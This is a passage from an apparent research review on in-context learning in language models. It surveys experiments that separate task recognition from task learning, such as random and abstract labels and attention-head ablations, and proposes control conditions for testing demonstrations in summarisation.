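| Synthetic training data | Weak | Random best in 20 of 63 cases, similar in 16 | Too little variety |
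| Robot tasks | None | +0.1 | Similarity does not predict usefulness |

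## Experiments that separate task recognition from task learning

A tie between random and retrieved demonstrations doesn't show whether the model learned anything from either. Researchers have tried to find out by damaging the demonstrations, for instance by giving film reviews the wrong labels. This should greatly reduce performance if the model learns the task from its prompt, but have little effect if it only has to recognise the task. Almost all of this work is on classification, because labels are easy to change.

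### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out mathematically what pure recognition would look like. In their account, every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. A model that predicts the text well has to infer the concept as it goes along, and it can do the same with the demonstrations in a prompt. If we call the concept a task *t*, and write *D* for the demonstrations and *x* for the test input, the model's prediction is a sum over tasks:

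$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_t p(t \mid D, x)\; p(y \mid t, x)$$

The first factor is the probability of the task given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the output given that task.

Demonstrations change the first factor. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds of a task by how much better that task explains it than the alternatives do. Suppose that a model has only an article to go on, and gives a probability of 0.02 to a summary coming next and 0.98 to everything else, mostly more of the story. The odds of summarising are 1 to 49. If a demonstration is 50 times as probable under summarising as under the alternatives, the odds become 50 to 49, which is a probability of 0.51. A second demonstration makes them 2,500 to 49, or 0.98. The last column shows what would happen with demonstrations that were ten times as informative:

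| Demonstrations | Each favours summarising 50 to 1 | Each favours summarising 500 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |

Better demonstrations can add only 0.02 to the probability when the prompt contains two, but 0.40 when it contains one, so the choice could still matter in a very short prompt. However, the summarisation prompts that Li, Lv and colleagues used also contained "TL;DR:", which presumably raises the starting probability. If the starting probability were 0.5, a single ordinary demonstration would raise it to 0.98.

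This explains how random demonstrations could be sufficient, but it leaves out one way in which retrieved ones help. In the formula, the output depends on the demonstrations only through the task, so the model can't copy a label or phrase from a similar example. The formula therefore can't explain the large gain from retrieval on film reviews in the same study, where the task was surely familiar. It could if tasks were defined more narrowly, so that "summarise a clinical trial" and "summarise a match report" counted as two. Similar demonstrations would then identify the right task faster, but the theory would no longer predict that random and retrieved demonstrations perform equally well.

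Prompts also differ from ordinary documents. One example prompt from Xie and colleagues reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". In a real biography, a nationality is usually followed by an occupation, and rarely by another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a model can still reach the best possible accuracy if the information within each example outweighs the noise from the transitions between examples. In some of their tests on artificial data, models did worse with a few examples than with none, apparently because of this noise.

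### Rules that the model has never met

If a task starts with a probability of one in a trillion, eight demonstrations that each favour it by 50 to 1 raise that probability to about 0.98, but no number of demonstrations can raise a probability of zero. Xie and colleagues exclude the zero case by assuming that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the pretraining documents.

They also tested what happens without that assumption. They generated an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts, each defined by the probabilities that one symbol follows another. Transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) trained on this corpus predicted better when the prompt contained more and longer examples. A four-layer transformer failed to learn five new concepts from prompts based on them.

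Large language models are less limited than this. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on Xie and colleagues' theory describes a test in which Rong gave GPT-3 an invented classification task that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and GPT-3 performed it almost perfectly. The post suggests that a concept may consist of several parts, such as a subject and an operation, and that a model can combine familiar parts in a new way. Swapping one set of labels for another could be a familiar operation of this kind. This explanation is plausible, but it makes "a task the model already knew" much harder to define, because nearly any task people would think of breaks down into familiar parts.

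*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) supports the same point mathematically in a very simple case. Its models see pairs of *x* and *y* from a noisy linear rule, *y* = ⟨*x*,*w*⟩ + ε, and have to predict the next *y*. Each vector *w* is a different task. A model can do well on a *w* it was not trained on, and its error depends on how closely the distribution of test tasks matches that of pretraining tasks. More variety in pretraining lowered the error when the two matched well, but could raise it when they didn't. If language models behave similarly, they should pick up a new house style for news summaries easily but struggle with an arbitrary code, though linear regression is very different from writing summaries.

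There is also some doubt about whether language models do Bayesian inference at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, this means the learner can't expect its prediction to drift in a known direction as more examples arrive. The formula may therefore be a useful approximation of how recognition changes a prediction, rather than a description of what the model computes.

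### Random labels barely hurt classification

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. The models received 16 demonstrations, with either the true labels or labels drawn at random from the allowed set. Each model was tested with the direct method, which picks the label that is most probable after the input, and the channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

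Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Models still scored much higher with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none. A classifier trained conventionally on random labels would learn nothing, so the models must have learned which labels go with which inputs during pretraining.

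Min and colleagues then took away other parts of the demonstrations to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the allowed set | 0 to 5 points below true labels |
| Random sentences from another corpus as inputs | Usually 3 to 16 points below random labels |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points below random labels (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
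| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |

So the models did use the demonstrations, which showed what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, and that an answer follows each input. Min and colleagues point out that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their results suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they do learn if the term includes adjusting to a kind of text and a layout.

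Random demonstrations for summarisation keep all of these parts and also have correct summaries. This fits Li and colleagues' conjecture well, but Min and colleagues used only randomly sampled inputs, so their experiment doesn't show whether retrieved inputs would do better.

### Objections to the random-label result

With two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct, so Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type that they describe, the demonstrations kept 92 to 100 per cent of their benefit. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the score fell by nearly 10 points.

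The averages also hide large differences. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) analysed the experiments further and found that models are sensitive to the labels only in some settings. In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that this work found a substantial drop in classification performance when the labels were reversed.

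The effect of shuffling labels also changes when there are more of them. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) tested tasks such as identifying what a user wants from a message. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations reduced accuracy more than any other change to the prompt, and the loss grew with the number of demonstrations. Accuracy stayed well above chance, so the models still drew some information from the label names. The larger of the two models lost more accuracy, probably because it was better at learning the false pairings.

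A different kind of objection concerns what the gain from demonstrations consists of. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, split it into three parts. Some answers are wrong because they are not among the allowed labels, such as "neutral" when the choice is between positive and negative. Others name an allowed label in a form that the scoring program fails to recognise. The rest are in order, and either right or wrong. If *W* answers go from wrong to right within this last group when demonstrations are added, and *R* go from right to wrong, then for *N* test inputs

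$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{W - R}{N}$$

This is the only one of the three parts that reflects better judgement about the input.

Long and colleagues gave five random demonstrations to four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets. Most of the gain came from answers moving into the allowed set or the expected form. Discrimination was small and unstable because *R* was often about as large as *W*, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Listing the allowed labels in an instruction worked about as well as the demonstrations. Retrieved demonstrations improved discrimination considerably, and the models' answers closely followed the labels of the retrieved examples. This supports the view that retrieval helps with film reviews because the model can copy a likely label.

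In summarisation, the equivalent of an answer outside the allowed set might be a page of rambling text or a question about the article. Demonstrations that prevent such outputs would raise the score a great deal without improving the model's choice of what to include.

### Labels without meaning

Random labels show how well a model performs without correct pairs. Testing whether it can use correct pairs requires removing the labels' associations from pretraining. Pan and colleagues ran both tests on 16 classification datasets, comparing true labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers. They changed which number stood for which meaning in every prompt, because models tend to associate even "0" with negative reviews after pretraining.

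The experiments covered base models from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). With random labels, accuracy changed little with model size or the number of demonstrations. Given eight such demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5. Task recognition therefore does not require a large model or many demonstrations.

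Abstract labels gave a very different result. Small models did poorly with them, mostly worse than with random labels, and extra demonstrations didn't help. Large models improved steadily with more demonstrations. With 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with the true ones. LLaMA also improved but still did better with true labels. The performance gap between true and random labels was also small in small models and grew with model size, which helps reconcile Min and colleagues' average with the objections to it.

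GPT-Neo has 2.7 billion parameters, the same as one of the smaller OPT models. If it behaves like them, it could recognise a summarisation task from its prompt but would learn little new from the demonstration pairs. Its large gains from retrieval on MTOP, the commands dataset, are consistent with this, since copying the structure of a similar command is much easier than inferring a rule.

The design separates recognition from learning imperfectly, for two reasons. First, a large model may learn from random labels and do worse as a result, so its score with them can understate how well it recognises the task. Second, abstract labels require the model to learn only a code, because it already knows the difference between a good and a bad review from pretraining and just has to work out that 1 stands for good. Pan and colleagues concede that matching patterns in the prompt to known concepts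 like this might count as an advanced form of recognition.

Wang and colleagues later used the same three kinds of labels to follow both abilities through pretraining. They tested saved checkpoints of open models and counted how often accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels moved in opposite directions, each by more than 1 point. In some models this happened in more than half of the intervals between checkpoints, and models with more intense competition between the two abilities tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.59). The counts alone are weak evidence of competition, because unrelated fluctuations would also go in opposite directions about half the time, but they do suggest that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

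### Separate attention heads

If task recognition and task learning are separate processes, different parts of the network might carry them out. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for these parts among the attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds a vector to the model's internal state. The inner products of the final state with each vocabulary token's vector determine the next token.

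Write *a* for a head's output at the end of the prompt, and *w*_y for the vector of a label *y*. The label vectors span a small subspace, and *Pa* is the part of *a* that lies inside it. The score for recognition is the length of this part, ‖*Pa*‖, which is large when the head makes labels in general more prominent. The score for learning is

$$\frac{\operatorname{average}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^{\top}(w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

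where *y*\* is the right label and *y*′ runs over the wrong ones. It is large when the head favours the right label over the others.

For example, suppose the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is the correct label. A head that adds (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that adds (1, −1, 0) has a score of 1.4 on both measures.

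Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by these scores on seven classification datasets, using eight demonstrations per prompt. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and repeated the work on five other models with up to 34 billion parameters. They then switched off the top 3 per cent of heads of each type. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were labels, right or wrong, fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30 per cent but the share of answers that were labels dropped by only about 10 per cent, so the model still usually answered with a label but more often gave the wrong one.

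Experiments with damaged prompts were consistent with this. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving the labels paired with meaningless text, switching off the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, the original recognition heads mattered little, but the learning heads mattered as much as before.

In a further test, adding the recognition heads' outputs to the model's internal state during a prompt without demonstrations raised accuracy to about the level with demonstrations, while adding the learning heads' outputs had much less effect. In these datasets, then, a prompt without demonstrations mainly lacked a clear set of possible answers.

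The scores do not fully justify the names of the heads. A head that favours "positive" after a glowing review gets a high learning score even if it relies entirely on what the model learned about reviews in pretraining. The learning heads paid most attention to the test input, while the recognition heads attended to the labels in the demonstrations. By Pan and colleagues' definition, much of what the learning heads do with ordinary labels would be recognition. The test with arbitrary labels is better evidence of learning, because the model could get the mapping only from the prompt.

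Yang and colleagues did not test summaries, but their most relevant result for summarisation comes from a task in which the model wrote film reviews of up to 30 words with a given sentiment. The learning heads' outputs improved the reviews more than the recognition heads' outputs did, as graded by another language model. Yang and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing depends less on knowing a set of answers and more on what the demonstrations show about how input relates to output. It might equally depend on general writing ability, since any large model can already write a favourable review.

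### Good predictions from a badly recovered rule

A model can also learn something from its prompt without learning the rule behind the examples. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested this with 48 invented rules about items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. For example, the answer might be yes when one attribute is high and another is low or medium. For each rule, they gave four instruction-tuned models (24 to 72 billion parameters) 100 or 200 labelled examples, always enough to leave only one possible rule.

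The models labelled new items correctly 67 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rules were arbitrary, so this ability must have come from the examples. But when the researchers asked the models to state the rule and applied that rule to the same items, accuracy was only 50 to 63 per cent. No model ever listed exactly the right attributes. On average, the models named about seven, which was nearly all of them, although a rule used at most four.

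The models were much more accurate when given the true rule, so difficulty with applying an explicit rule does not explain the gap. Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the rule to see what they were missing. Given both the relevant attributes and their permitted levels, the models recovered 81 to 100 per cent of the rules that joined their conditions with "and" or "or". Either part alone was rarely enough. Adding a single wrong level to each attribute lowered recovery in 11 of 12 cases.

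The models may have labelled items by their similarity to the examples, which would work fairly well without a rule, or they may have used a rule they couldn't state. In either case, asking a model to describe the summaries in its prompt would be a poor test of what information it used from them, so the test has to rely on the model's outputs.

### Why summaries are harder to scramble

The obvious way to adapt Min and colleagues' test to summarisation is to give each demonstration article the summary of another, which changes only how articles and summaries are paired. Recognition in Pan and colleagues' strict sense would still be possible.

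Under the Bayesian account, a model that relies on recognition should do much worse after the summaries are swapped. A wrong label is only mild evidence that the task isn't sentiment classification, because people do misjudge reviews and there are few labels to choose from. It might be nine times less probable than the right label. A summary of the wrong article might contain ten words, including names, that don't fit. If each is nine times less probable than a word that fits, the whole summary is about 3.5 billion times less probable. A few such pairs would be overwhelming evidence that the task is something other than summarising, perhaps writing unrelated headlines. A drop in the score after swapping could therefore come from failed recognition as easily as from lost learning. No drop would be more informative, because it would mean that the model hardly used the pairing.

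Results on reasoning tasks hint at what to expect. Min and colleagues cite work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on demonstrations with worked solutions. Pairing each question with another question's solution hurt performance significantly, while wrong equations in an otherwise fitting solution did less harm than expected.

A milder form of damage, changing one fact in each summary but leaving it with its own article, would thus be closer to a wrong label. For example, the flood in the earlier example could cut off Lenford for three weeks instead of two. The summary would still be recognisable as a summary of that article. If such errors in the demonstrations made the model's own summaries less accurate, the model would have learned something from the relation between article and summary. Models became less faithful with XSum demonstrations, but this can't settle the question, because the style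 of those summaries may have been the cause.

### Controls for summarisation

A full test needs the same model to summarise the same articles under five conditions:

1. no demonstrations, only the article and "TL;DR:";
2. random articles, each with another article's summary;
3. the same random articles with their own summaries;
4. retrieved articles with their own summaries;
5. random articles with summaries that follow an invented rule.

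| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Swapped pairs minus no demonstrations | The benefit of seeing the layout, length and style, less any harm from the false pairing |
| Random true pairs minus swapped pairs | The value of correct pairing, for recognition and learning together |
| Retrieved pairs minus random true pairs | The value of choosing similar articles |
| Invented-rule pairs minus random true pairs, in how often outputs follow the rule | Learning of a new rule from the prompt |

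If the layout is enough to activate the ability, the first three differences should all be close to zero. If the model needs demonstrations to recognise the task, random true pairs should score well above a prompt with no demonstrations, and retrieved pairs should add little. A clear lead for retrieved pairs would mean that the model uses something in the individual examples, such as wording or a template.

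The invented rule has to depend on the article, since a model could pick up a fixed phrase or length from the summaries alone. For instance, each summary could begin with the last word of its article. The Lenford article ends in "two weeks", so its summary would become "Weeks: Flood cuts off Lenford for two weeks." The Harwick article ends in "2019", so a model that had learned the rule would start its summary with "2019:". The prompt would need several demonstrations, because one pair fits many rules. The rule should also change from prompt to prompt, as Pan and colleagues' number labels did. Liu and colleagues' results suggest testing on articles where the most likely wrong rules give different answers from the right one, so that a partly learned rule isn't mistaken for it.

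Success with an invented rule would show that a model can learn from summarisation demonstrations, but not that it does so when the summaries are ordinary and it already knows what to write. The first three comparisons are more informative about that case.

To avoid distorting the results, every condition with demonstrations should use the same number of them, with articles and summaries of about the same length, and all outputs should stop at the same point. Human ratings of faithfulness are necessary as well as ROUGE. If the difference in ROUGE between two summaries of the same article has a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess, detecting an average difference of half a point four times out of five would take about 2,000 articles. Testing both a small and a large base model would also be useful, because task learning grows with size. None of these controls changes the pretraining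 text, so finding out whether summaries in it supplied the ability would still require removing them from the corpus.

Nobody appears to have published the swapped or invented-rule conditions for summarisation. Min and colleagues guess that correct outputs may be unnecessary for open-ended generation too, but they left the experiment to others, as did Pan and colleagues. Long and colleagues, whose study included Reddit posts and SAMSum's chat conversations, found that models imitate the style of the demonstrations even without being told to. Tang and Dong came closest to the design with their comparison on SAMSum, where random demonstrations beat no demonstrations by only 0.6 points. Testing swapped pairs on the same conversations would show whether that small gain depended on having the right summaries.
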